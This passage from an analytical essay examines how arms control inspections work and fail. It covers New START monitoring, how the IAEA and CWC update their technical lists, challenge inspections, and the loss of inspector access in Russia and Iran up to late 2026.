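Monitoring at missile factories had also become one-sided. Under START I, Americans kept a permanent watch outside the plant at Votkinsk, where Russia assembled its mobile missiles. To persuade the Soviet Union to accept this, the United States had classified its own Peacekeeper missile as mobile, so that Soviet monitors could watch an American plant in return. It never deployed a Peacekeeper on a mobile launcher. Russia withdrew its monitors years before START I expired, after the United States had stopped making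 Peacekeeper motors. The Americans left Votkinsk in early December 2009, and New START did not provide for their return.

Critics objected that the United States could no longer count new missiles for itself as they left the factory. They added that Russia supplied the list of serial numbers, so nobody could be sure that each number was unique. They also argued that without notices or inspections after exercises, Russia might slip extra mobile missiles in among those returning to base.

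Defenders replied that Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens a year in the 1980s, so satellites could follow production more easily. Fifteen years of START I had also given the United States a good idea of how many missiles Russia had. Any that the Soviet Union had hidden before START I would be old and probably badly maintained. Ellen Tauscher, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, admitted that the United States would see less of Votkinsk but said the other measures would provide everything it needed.

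The defenders had the better case for 2010, but it depended on Russia continuing to build missiles slowly, which the treaty did not require. The critics were right that serial numbers could not fully replace the monitors. Inspectors would probably notice a copied number at a base where the database did not list it. But on each visit to a missile base they read the number of only one deployed missile, so two deployed missiles at the same base might share a number for years.

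Both countries used nearly all of their inspections. The State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that each carried out all 18 of its allotted inspections in 2011. Gottemoeller told reporters that when the Russians announced an inspection, the Americans would announce one about a day later (Air & Space Forces Magazine). By about 2020, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. If both had used their full quotas, they would have carried out 324 inspections in nine years.

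In January 2023, shortly before Russia suspended the treaty, the State Department reported that Russia was refusing inspections. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that without inspections the United States could not precisely verify how many warheads Russia had deployed, although the department thought the total was probably still below 1,550. American satellites could photograph silos and submarines, but they could not count the warheads inside a missile's front section.

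## Who can change the lists once a treaty is in force?

New START's inspectors worked from lists of equipment, missile types and procedures that negotiators had drawn up in 2010. Such lists go out of date as manufacturers replace instruments, chemists make new poisons and engineers design new kinds of industrial plant. If every update needed the consent of every parliament, governments would rarely propose one. But a government that lets others rewrite its obligations could have to admit inspectors to places it never agreed to open. Most inspection treaties therefore make technical details easier to change than basic rights.

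| What changes | Who proposes | Who decides, and by what majority | Can one state stay out? | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol: both annexes | Any IAEA member or the secretariat | The Board, after advice from an expert group; normally by consensus | No | 4 months after the Board's decision |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: full amendment | Any member state | A special conference, by a majority of all members with no vote against; those in favour must then ratify | No, but one vote against is enough to block it | 30 days after the last required ratification |
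| Chemical Weapons Convention: schedules and technical details | Any member state | The Executive Council recommends, and silence for 90 days counts as consent; if anyone objects, the conference of all members decides, by two-thirds if it cannot reach consensus | No | Normally 180 days after notice of approval |
| New START: treaty text | Either side | Both governments, followed by ratification | Either can refuse | When they exchange ratifications |
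| New START: technical parts of the Protocol | Either side | Both sides, in a joint commission | Either can refuse | As agreed, sometimes on signature |
| One state's Subsidiary Arrangements or small quantities protocol | The IAEA or the state | The IAEA and the state together | Yes, by not agreeing | As the two agree |

### The annexes nobody has amended

The IAEA secretariat's third draft of the Additional Protocol let the Board add items to the manufacturing list by a two-thirds vote, with immediate effect. Rosenthal and colleagues describe three objections to letting the Board decide alone. Spain and Mexico, which did not always have seats on the Board, wanted changes to also need approval from the General Conference, where every member has a vote. Egypt, Germany, Syria and the Czech Republic proposed that no change should bind a state without its consent. Finland proposed giving each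 state 90 days to opt out of all or part of a change. The secretariat replied that governments increasingly let technical agreements change without each party's approval, because getting everyone's approval took so long.

Belgium would not accept changes by the Board alone either, but it wanted to avoid an "à la carte" protocol with different duties for different states. It suggested that a committee of experts, open to every member, review the lists and advise the Board. Germany had by then decided that individual consent would be too cumbersome. It preferred Belgium's idea to the procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it considered very complicated. The negotiating committee adopted the Belgian plan and refused to let the secretariat help pick the experts. At Germany's request, it also gave states four months instead of three to comply.

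The IAEA Board's formal power is strong, because one decision automatically updates the annexes of every Additional Protocol (Mayhew 2023). But Goodman and Stern (2023) found in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* that nobody had formally proposed using it in 26 years.

The nuclear suppliers have kept revising the list from which Annex II was copied. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes*, count ten additions between 1997 and 2013. One is equipment for turning uranium dioxide into uranium tetrachloride, which electromagnetic separators like Iraq's use as feed. Suppliers have listed this equipment since 2000, but Annex II has no entry for it, so an exporting government may have no duty to tell the IAEA about a sale. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, gives other examples,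 including electrorefiners, which separate materials from used fuel, and accelerator-driven systems, which are missing from the manufacturing list.

The agency still learns a lot from the old lists. Goodman and Stern report that its analysts have built timelines partly from declared exports, and that these have sometimes contradicted what a state told the agency. They also note that technical lists are unusual in safeguards. The 1971 agreement describes most duties in general terms that fit any kind of plant, so it has needed less updating.

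The one serious attempt at a review took place in Committee 25, which the Board set up in 2005 after an American proposal. In 2006 the secretariat suggested that the Board create an expert group to look at the annexes. The committee could not agree on this or on any other recommendation. In *Proactive or Reactive*, Mayhew blames a vague mandate, developing countries' frustration over slow nuclear disarmament, and bad feeling after the invasion of Iraq. Some members also blocked the creation of technical working groups, so delegates discussed satellite images and laboratory capacity in the same meetings as Israel's nuclear status.

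Since then, according to Sevini and colleagues, the secretariat and the member states have each preferred the other to move first. Some governments may also fear having to change their own laws. Governments are probably more reluctant because they cannot opt out of an amendment, so one that dislikes a possible amendment has to stop it before the Board adopts it. The experts' advice has no legal force, so the Board could outvote such a government, but it prefers consensus on questions like this.

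Goodman and Stern suggest starting with the voluntary reporting scheme of 1993, whose list the Board can amend without an expert group, as it did in 1994 and 1996. The scheme is nearly dormant. In 2022, 35 states and the European Union were committed to it, but few were sending reports. Updating the list would therefore give the agency little information at first, but it would show which governments object to the new items and why.

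### How Novichok agents reached Schedule 1

The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure, which Germany had thought too complicated, has produced several changes. Article XV sets out two routes. For a full amendment, a state sends its text to the Director-General, who circulates it. If, within 30 days, at least a third of the members support considering it, the members hold a special conference. The amendment passes if a majority of all members vote for it and none votes against, and it takes effect once every state that voted for it has ratified it. With 193 members, an amendment needs at least 97 votes in favour and as many ratifications. Members have never amended the treaty this way.

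The simplified route covers administrative and technical changes to the annexes, and every change to the schedules, however important. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the council recommends approval and no member objects within another 90 days, the change passes without a vote. If any member objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all members, which can approve it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

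Article XV excludes three things from this route:

- Part X of the Verification Annex, on challenge inspections
- the definitions that apply only to those inspections
- the sections of the Confidentiality Annex on general principles and on protecting secrets during visits.

The exclusions protect the compromise reached in 1992. A two-thirds majority can't weaken the challenge inspections that some governments wanted, or remove the managed access that reassured governments worried about their secrets.

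The early changes were small. The treaty required 30 days' notice before anyone moved a Schedule 1 chemical across a border, which delayed shipments of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in medical and diagnostic work. In 1999 a change proposed by Canada removed the waiting period for shipments of up to 5 milligrams. A 2005 change let Libya convert a former weapons plant to make medicines after the treaty's deadline for such conversions had passed.

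Nobody used the procedure to list a new warfare agent until after the Salisbury attack of March 2018, although there had been earlier warnings. The Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov had written publicly about the Novichok programme in the 1990s and published chemical structures in a book in 2008. Before the treaty's 2013 review conference, the OPCW's scientific advisers said they had too little information to comment on whether such agents existed.

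In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. They listed families because a chemist could escape a ban on one compound by slightly altering the molecule. Russia, which denied any part in the Salisbury attack, then proposed its own list of five groups of chemicals. The Executive Council recommended the Western proposal in January 2019 but did not back the Russian one in February. Russia then objected to the council's recommendation, which sent the matter to the conference.

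The objection could have led to a vote, which Russia would probably have lost, but the two sides negotiated instead. Russia dropped a disputed group from its list, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. Schedule 1 gained four entries: the two families in the Western proposal, one more Novichok agent, and a chemically quite different family of nerve agents called carbamates. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

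That is fairly quick for a change that binds 193 states, partly because of the procedure. Any member can propose a change, each stage has a deadline, and a government that does nothing is treated as agreeing. Under the Additional Protocol, the Board has no deadline to act, so the annexes stay as they are if governments do nothing. But the chemical procedure also needed a political push, since governments could have proposed the same entries ten years earlier.

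Even the new list soon proved incomplete. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. OPCW analysts found a nerve agent that resembled two of the new entries but was on no schedule. The general purpose criterion still made it illegal as a weapon, but a factory making it would not have had to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

### What the joint commissions could settle

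START I and New START had few parties, so a commission of their delegates could change technical rules by agreement. START I's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission reached dozens of agreements. A US Department of Defense list of their titles runs to number 55 and covers matters such as airports of entry, types of inspection aircraft and radiation detectors. In Agreement 32, the commission changed the equipment lists to improve the "viability and effectiveness" of the inspection rules.

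Those lists were detailed. The version in the US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* (2002) allows each team from the Soviet side five 30-metre measuring tapes, four plumb bobs, a roll of tape and an inspection suitcase. This detail prevents arguments when inspectors arrive, but it also means that someone has to approve each new piece of equipment, such as a camera.

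Some agreements covered more than equipment. One changed the periods for conducting several kinds of inspection, and another removed a site called Bershet' from the list of places open to suspect-site inspection. The commission could therefore narrow the scope of inspection as well as adjust its methods.

New START was more explicit about which changes required ratification. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the two sides could change the Protocol and its annexes through their joint commission, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, as long as the changes did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Any other change required an amendment, which both countries had to ratify. The commission's Agreement Number 1 (Bilateral Consultative Commission, 2012) covered how each side would demonstrate its equipment for playing back missile test data.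 Agreement Number 3, reached that September, listed the equipment and took effect the day it was signed.

Since neither government could impose a change on the other, the line mostly protected the legislatures that had approved the treaty. An American president could not agree to open a new class of bases to inspection without the Senate's approval. The treaty let the two governments extend it once, for up to five years, without a Senate vote. They did so in 2021, which kept the limits and inspection rules in force but did not update them.

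The commission had much less power over new weapons. New missiles and bombers that met the treaty's definitions counted automatically. If a "new kind" of strategic weapon fell outside them, either side could raise the question in the commission, but the country deploying the weapon did not have to wait for an answer. This became a practical concern in 2018, when Russia announced a nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2019 General John Hyten, who commanded American strategic forces, wanted to expand the treaty to count weapons like these. The change required Russia's agreement, which Russia never gave.

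### An earlier deadline for plant designs

Governments can also change what inspectors learn without amending the treaty. The 1971 model agreement requires states to provide the design of a new nuclear plant as early as possible before nuclear material arrives, but leaves the deadline to the Subsidiary Arrangements. The usual deadline, which had helped Iraq, was 180 days before arrival. In 1991 the secretariat asked for preliminary designs as soon as a government decided to build a plant.

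Rosenthal and colleagues record several practical objections. Germany, with support from Canada, Cuba and Egypt, said it was hard to know so early in a project what information mattered. Bulgaria pointed out that foreign firms often helped to design plants and might have to consent. India and Zaire thought collecting early details would cost too much for what it revealed. Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, suggested that states supply the information in stages, and the secretariat revised its proposal accordingly. A state would announce its plans when it decided to build, then complete a full design questionnaire at least 180 days before construction began.

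The Board approved the new deadline in February 1992, but it could only call on states to accept it. The agency then had to agree the change with each state. Iran did not accept it until 2003. In March 2007, after the Security Council had imposed sanctions, Iran announced that it was returning to the old rule, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the new one. The agency replied that neither party could change the Subsidiary Arrangements alone.

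The deadline for submitting designs mattered in September 2009, when Iran revealed that it was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The plant's design was not yet due under the old rule but was already late under the new one. The IAEA had the better legal argument, because the safeguards agreement says the two parties change these arrangements together and doesn't require a parliament to ratify them. Iran applied the new rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in 2021. In November 2025 the IAEA's Board repeated that Iran must apply it.

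### Closing a gap for states with little nuclear material

Most countries have very little nuclear material. Since the early 1970s, the agency has offered them a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the duties in their safeguards agreements. A state qualified if it had no material in a nuclear plant and stayed below certain limits, such as 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 1 kilogram of plutonium or other material usable in a bomb.

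The original text suspended both inspections and the state's first report on its nuclear material, so the agency could not check whether a state qualified. The secretariat discussed this weakness internally in the 1990s but did not formally raise it with the Board until its report on safeguards in 2003.

In May 2005 the Director General offered the Board a choice between ending these protocols and rewriting their standard text. The Board agreed in June that the protocols had a weakness and chose in September to rewrite the text. Under the new version, a state must send a first report and inspectors may visit. The exemption now ends when the state decides to build a nuclear plant, rather than when material arrives there. Mayhew attributes the speed of the decision to a clear explanation of the problem, two concrete options and a great deal of consultation, including a seminar that eased worries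 about cost.

The Board could refuse to approve any more protocols on the old text, but it could not rewrite those already in force, so it had to ask each state to amend its protocol or give it up. By September 2022, amended protocols were in force for 75 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Mayhew counted 26 states still using the old text. Saudi Arabia, one of the holdouts, was planning nuclear power stations but did not give up its protocol until the end of 2024. States that newly adopt a protocol get the revised text, as Timor-Leste did in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA.

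### May a secretariat widen its own scope?

For the design rule and the small quantities protocol, the secretariat asked the Board for a decision and then each state for its consent. It used a different process for the state-level concept, its method for deciding how much to inspect in each country.

Inspectors used to follow standard criteria for each type of plant, so two similar reactors got similar attention wherever they were. As a result, countries with many reactors and clean records took up a large share of the inspectors' time. After 1997 the secretariat began to look at each country as a whole. Its analysts work out how a state could obtain material for a bomb, including through secret plants, and plan inspections to cover the most plausible routes. Once the agency has reached its broader conclusion about a country, it may make fewer routine visits there. The Board accepted an early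 version of this approach, called integrated safeguards, in 2002 with little argument, partly because it was expected to save money.

The secretariat later gave the broader approach its present name and planned to extend it to every state with a safeguards agreement. In 2012 Russia led a challenge. Critics argued that the secretariat had developed the approach without the Board's approval and was changing the terms on which states had accepted inspection. Under the old criteria, a government could predict what inspectors would do and compare its treatment with its neighbour's. If staff judged each country separately, politics could influence the result. Critics also worried about intelligence supplied by rival governments, much as Australia had in 1970. Joyner's narrow reading of the 1971 agreement supports this side, since it limits the agency to the tasks and tools the text spells out.

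The secretariat answered that it was only deciding how to use rights it already had. The 1971 agreement lists the features of a state's fuel cycle and the quality of its accounting among the factors that determine how much inspection it gets. The concept did not let inspectors enter any new place or exceed the yearly ceilings. Treating countries identically would also waste effort, since a country with one small research reactor has fewer routes to a bomb than one with an enrichment plant. Under Rockwood's wider reading, the agency must check that declarations are complete, so such an analysis seems to be part of its job.

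The Director General issued one explanation of the concept in 2013 and a much longer one in 2014. The second listed six factors the secretariat would consider for each country, all concerning its safeguards, nuclear activities or cooperation with the agency. The secretariat also promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations for either side. In September 2014 the Board took note of the second document, which is a weaker step than approving it.

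The secretariat was right that an inspectorate must be able to choose where to spend its time, and the 1971 text gave it that discretion. The critics also had a good point about accountability. When staff change how they weigh information, a country can face more inspections and questions without its government having a new clause to accept or reject. Publishing the factors partly met this concern, since a government can now argue that its treatment doesn't fit the published factors. But it still can't see all the information behind the judgment, especially information that another government supplied in confidence.

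## What happens when inspectors suspect cheating or a state refuses them?

Confidential intelligence from another government led to the IAEA's most serious early dispute over access, with North Korea in 1993. North Korea was already running large nuclear plants without inspection when its safeguards agreement came into force on 10 April 1992. It then sent the agency its first report, and inspectors had to check whether it was complete.

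### The plutonium samples from Yongbyon

According to Rosenthal and colleagues, North Korea declared a small reactor and a "radiochemical laboratory" at Yongbyon. The laboratory was in fact a large plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. North Korea told the agency that it had run the plant only once, on a few dozen damaged fuel elements, and had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. Inspectors analysed samples of the plutonium and residue wiped from the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff had handled it. The results pointed to several runs.

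A laboratory can tell roughly when someone separated a batch of plutonium. The isotope plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year, and about 14 percent within three years. Plutonium from a single run should all appear the same age, but North Korea's plutonium appeared to vary in age.

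The United States suspected that North Korea had secretly removed up to a full core of fuel from the reactor in 1989 and reprocessed it. It gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures near the plant, which looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste. Analysing the waste would have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea refused access, saying the structures were military sites with no connection to the plant.

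In February 1993 Hans Blix formally requested a special inspection. When North Korea rejected that too, he took the matter to the Board of Governors, where the secretariat showed the American images. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Board was essentially "stunned to silence". It then invoked the clause on essential and urgent matters for the first time and demanded access without delay. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which also called on it to comply, without success.

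American diplomats then negotiated with North Korea directly. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze the Yongbyon plants under IAEA supervision. The two governments left the question of its past plutonium production for a later stage, which they never reached. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Rosenthal and colleagues argue that the agency did its own job well, because it detected the mismatch, investigated it and reported it. This seems fair. The agency managed this without the Additional Protocol, though it helped that the suspicious activity all took place at or beside declared plants. But the demand for a special inspection didn't get inspectors into the waste stores, and mainly turned a technical doubt into an open refusal that governments could act on.

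The agency had carried out only one special inspection before this, in Romania, where a new government invited it to clarify what the previous one had done. It is not known to have demanded one since North Korea refused. In 2011 the Board reported Syria to the Security Council over a building that Israel had bombed in 2007. The agency thought the building was very likely a reactor, but it had never invoked its right to a special inspection there.

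### When inspectors and spies work together

Before the 1990s, the agency was reluctant to accept outside intelligence, and governments were reluctant to supply it. Rosenthal and colleagues note that in the year before the Gulf War, several states were tracking and intercepting Iraq's secret purchases of centrifuge equipment but didn't give the agency evidence about specific sites. At least one state already suspected Al Tarmiya, where Iraq was building an enrichment plant. Even if that state had told the agency, the agency might not have been able to act, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

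After the war, intelligence made the inspections in Iraq far more effective. Governments told the first IAEA team to look for enrichment at Al Tarmiya, guided the second to places where Iraq was hiding equipment, and directed the sixth to a large store of documents on the weapons programme. Blix concluded that the agency had to use all the information it could get, including from other governments.

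The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which looked for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles, depended even more on governments, which lent it many of its staff and much of its equipment. In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. In March the Post reported that American agencies had spied on the Iraqi military for three years without the commission's knowledge, partly through the equipment that relayed pictures from its monitoring cameras. Some of the eavesdropping was meant to help inspectors find what Iraq was hiding, but Iraq's military communications were also useful for other purposes, particularly to the United States, which was bombing Iraq. The commission's head, Richard Butler, denied that it had knowingly spied for anyone.

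The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British forces attacked, and UN inspectors did not return to search for weapons until November 2002. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the commission with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees. Blix, who led the new body, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but would get none in return.

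These changes addressed the worst of the problem, though no inspectorate can easily check what is inside every piece of equipment it borrows. The damage to trust also extended beyond Iraq, because after 1999 a reluctant host could point to a case in which inspections had been used for spying. Khrushchev had already suspected in 1963 that inspectors would be spies, and Coe and Vaynman's theory assumes that a host will fear this.

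### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

In 2004 the Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention* noted that American officials had questioned the declarations of Iran, China and Russia, but that no country had requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2020 article by law student Greengarden, found that this was still true. OPCW inspectors had carried out about 6,600 routine inspections by October 2017, but there is still no public record of a challenge request.

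One explanation is that governments fear retaliation. An accused state can demand an inspection of its accuser, which may have sensitive sites of its own. Greengarden suggests that several countries make the request together, so that none of them stands out, and expects the Executive Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. That expectation is too optimistic. Greengarden argues that the council's three-quarters rule would let an American request proceed, but the same rule would let a retaliatory request proceed if as few as 11 members abstained or sided with the state making it.

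American law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia, China, India and even some American allies had threatened to copy the American exemptions. A state that the United States accused of cheating could therefore refuse inspectors and cite American law as its excuse.

Governments also worry that inspectors will find nothing, which would let a guilty state claim that the OPCW had cleared it. Greengarden answers that the treaty sets no limit on the number of requests, so the accuser can ask again, but other governments would probably want better evidence the second time. Member states have also made it harder for inspectors to bring back evidence by allowing hosts to photocopy inspectors' notebooks at the end of a visit. The official reason was to protect secrets, but the Arms Control Association thought this left inspectors poorly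 placed to record signs of cheating.

The accuser also has to supply evidence. In 2000 the United States said publicly that Iran was still making chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of agent, but it never requested an inspection. Greengarden cites the chemical weapons expert Jonathan Tucker, who thought Washington may not have wanted to expose its sources. The intelligence may also have been too weak to show anyone.

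Finally, governments have less confrontational options. The treaty says that members should, "whenever possible", first try to settle doubts by consulting each other. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust these consultations before it can request an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the drafting history supports the EU's reading, since negotiators replaced "shall" with the weaker "should, whenever possible". In October 2021, 45 countries used the consultation procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of Navalny. Russia answered largely with questions of its own. The exchange required little of the 45 governments, but it settled nothing.

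### The case for a challenge inspection in Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to bomb the country, and gave up the stockpile it declared. The chemical attacks continued. Researchers cited by Greengarden documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and attributed about 98 percent of them to the government. On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites, 76 of them at a research centre at Barzah, outside Damascus.

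Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. The strikes showed that they knew where the sites were. At least twelve members of the Executive Council had supported the strikes, enough to stop the council from blocking a request. A challenge inspection could also have covered the buildings where Syria made or kept the chemicals, whereas OPCW inspectors investigating an alleged attack can go only to the places it may have affected.

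Some of the usual objections have little force here. The United States had little reason to keep secret the location of a building it was about to destroy, and a Syrian demand to inspect American sites would have been more an irritation than a threat. Greengarden also argues that thousands of videos from victims' phones had removed the need to reveal secret sources. This is less convincing, because a challenge request has to identify where the host may be hiding chemicals, and the videos showed where they had fallen.

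The risk of finding nothing was much more serious. OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice in 2017, under a special decision of the Executive Council. They found no scheduled chemicals in their samples and saw nothing that broke the treaty. Greengarden points out that the first visit came more than five weeks after Syria received notice, and that the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have been faster and harder to restrict. But chlorine is not a scheduled chemical, and scientists at Barzah said they were doing pharmaceutical work, which commonly uses chlorine. Greengarden suggests looking for chlorinated residues in wood, textiles and concrete. These could show that chlorine had been in a room, but inspectors would still have had to work out what it was for.

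American officials also believed that much of Syria's remaining stock was elsewhere, some of it in schools and apartment buildings. A state that keeps its chemicals in ordinary buildings can move them in the days before inspectors enter. The best argument for requesting an inspection in 2018 was therefore that Syria might have refused, which would have been a plain breach of the treaty, as North Korea's refusal was in 1993. The three governments could have made the request before they decided whether to bomb.

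Governments chose to have the OPCW investigate the attacks in Syria. Its Fact-Finding Mission, created in 2014, could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to identify who. A joint UN and OPCW body named culprits until late 2017, when Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate. In June 2018, at a special conference requested by Britain and others, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify culprits itself. The secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which in April 2020 held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks on Ltamenah in 2017. In January 2023 the team reached the same conclusion about Douma.

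The new team avoided several of the problems that had discouraged challenge requests. No single government had to act as the accuser, and each investigation started from an attack that the OPCW had already confirmed, so the team was sure to have something to report. Syria refused to cooperate, but the team could still use interviews, samples, satellite images and expert analysis. But it investigated attacks only after they had happened, and it had no power to search for the weapons behind them. Inspectors first entered undeclared sites after Assad's government fell in December 2024, when the new authorities let them in.

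### Can an unused right still deter?

The right to request a challenge inspection can deter cheating even if no one uses it. If governments know that inspectors could arrive at any building within days, they may decide not to hide anything, and then nobody has a reason to request an inspection. On this view, the lack of challenge inspections could be a sign of success. Governments also continue to prepare for them. The OPCW held a trial in the United States in 2001 and another exercise in 2011, and American forces rehearsed at a base in Charleston as late as 2019.

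The opposite view is that a right loses its force if nobody uses it. Greengarden quotes Tucker's warning that each year of disuse makes a request more politically charged and raises the standard of proof others will expect.

The two views differ mainly over what a potential cheat believes. In Coe and Vaynman's model, deterrence depends on the chance that monitoring catches a secret programme. A challenge inspection adds to that chance only if someone requests it and the inspectors then find something:

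added chance of detection = chance of a request × chance that the inspection succeeds

Suppose inspectors would find a hidden programme 60 percent of the time. If a cheating state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone will request an inspection, the right to request one adds 30 percentage points to its risk of being caught. If the state puts that chance at 5 percent, after nearly thirty years without a request, the right adds only 3 points. Better instruments or shorter deadlines can't make up for the difference, because even if inspectors always found the programme, the right would add only 5 points.

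Nobody can count the programmes that governments decided not to start, so the deterrence view is impossible to rule out. It is most plausible for states with a reputation to lose, which can't be sure that a rival will never request an inspection. It fails for Syria, whose government kept using chemical weapons while dozens of countries openly accused it and none requested an inspection. The longer the right to request an inspection goes unused, the more it depends on some government being willing to use it first.

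### How inspectors lost access to American and Russian bases

In March 2020, the two governments agreed to pause New START's routine inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Nobody suspected a violation, and each side kept sending data and notifications.

The inspections never resumed. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to restart them, Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection. It cited a clause that let a government close a base in exceptional circumstances, and complained that Western sanctions, closed airspace and visa rules made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. Applying the clause to every site in the country was a very broad reading of it. The United States replied that Russian inspectors were free to come. In November 2022 Russia also called off a meeting of the joint commission that was due to discuss the problem.

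On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would stay within the limits on warheads and missiles but stopped sending data, and over the following months the United States withheld its own data and notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the American government called Russia's decision legally invalid. This made no practical difference, because no agency or court could enforce the treaty and the United States could respond only by no longer complying with the same provisions.

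When New START expired on 5 February 2026, no inspections had taken place under it for almost six years. Putin had offered to observe the main limits for another year. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the offer, while Moscow says it never received an answer. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports of a handshake deal to respect the limits for six months. American officials denied that there was a deal, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

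DeCamp adds that, as of late September, there was no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Lewis and Stein point out, a submarine can return to port and leave again with more warheads on its missiles, and the other side would have no inspectors to count them. Even an agreement to respect the old numbers would have lacked the treaty's definitions, so each government could have decided for itself what counted.

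At the end of November 2026 there were still no negotiations on a replacement. The United States wants China to take part, and China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia says Britain and France should also join if China does. On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and announced a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association notes that the five recognised nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

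### Iran after the strikes

Iran reduced IAEA inspectors' access in stages. In February 2021, after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal and restored sanctions, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Inspectors could still visit declared plants, but they could no longer monitor the production of new centrifuges. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. In September 2023 it barred several of the most experienced inspectors. It did this under the right to reject individual inspectors, which governments had insisted on in 1971.

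Meanwhile the agency was asking Iran to explain uranium traces that its inspectors had found at several undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) reports that Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. The United States joined the attack later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law, citing the safety of its sites and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In September 2025 the two sides agreed on steps towards new inspections, but Iran abandoned the agreement within months.

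The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the Board demanded access but did not involve the Security Council, as the Associated Press reported in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). In August the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites without an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, reportedly by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) describes this as the first such report on Iran in 20 years and gives the unexplained uranium traces as the reason.

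Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) also describes a letter in which Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. That worry is credible after Iraq, and inspectors' reports on which tunnels and buildings survived would be useful to a future attacker.

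But Iran's legal case is weak. The 1971 model agreement lets a state restrict access in unusual circumstances only if it promptly arranges another way for the agency to do its work, and Iran hasn't offered one that the agency accepts. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, calls access a legal obligation. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. But the United States had itself bombed the sites and made the threats that Iran was citing, so Iran can easily reject the four countries' assurance.

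In the three months before that meeting, the only site the agency inspected in Iran was the Bushehr power station, which the strikes had not damaged. The agency has never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran first told it about in June 2025. Inspectors were due to go there on the day the strikes began, and the agency says it still "does not know" exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

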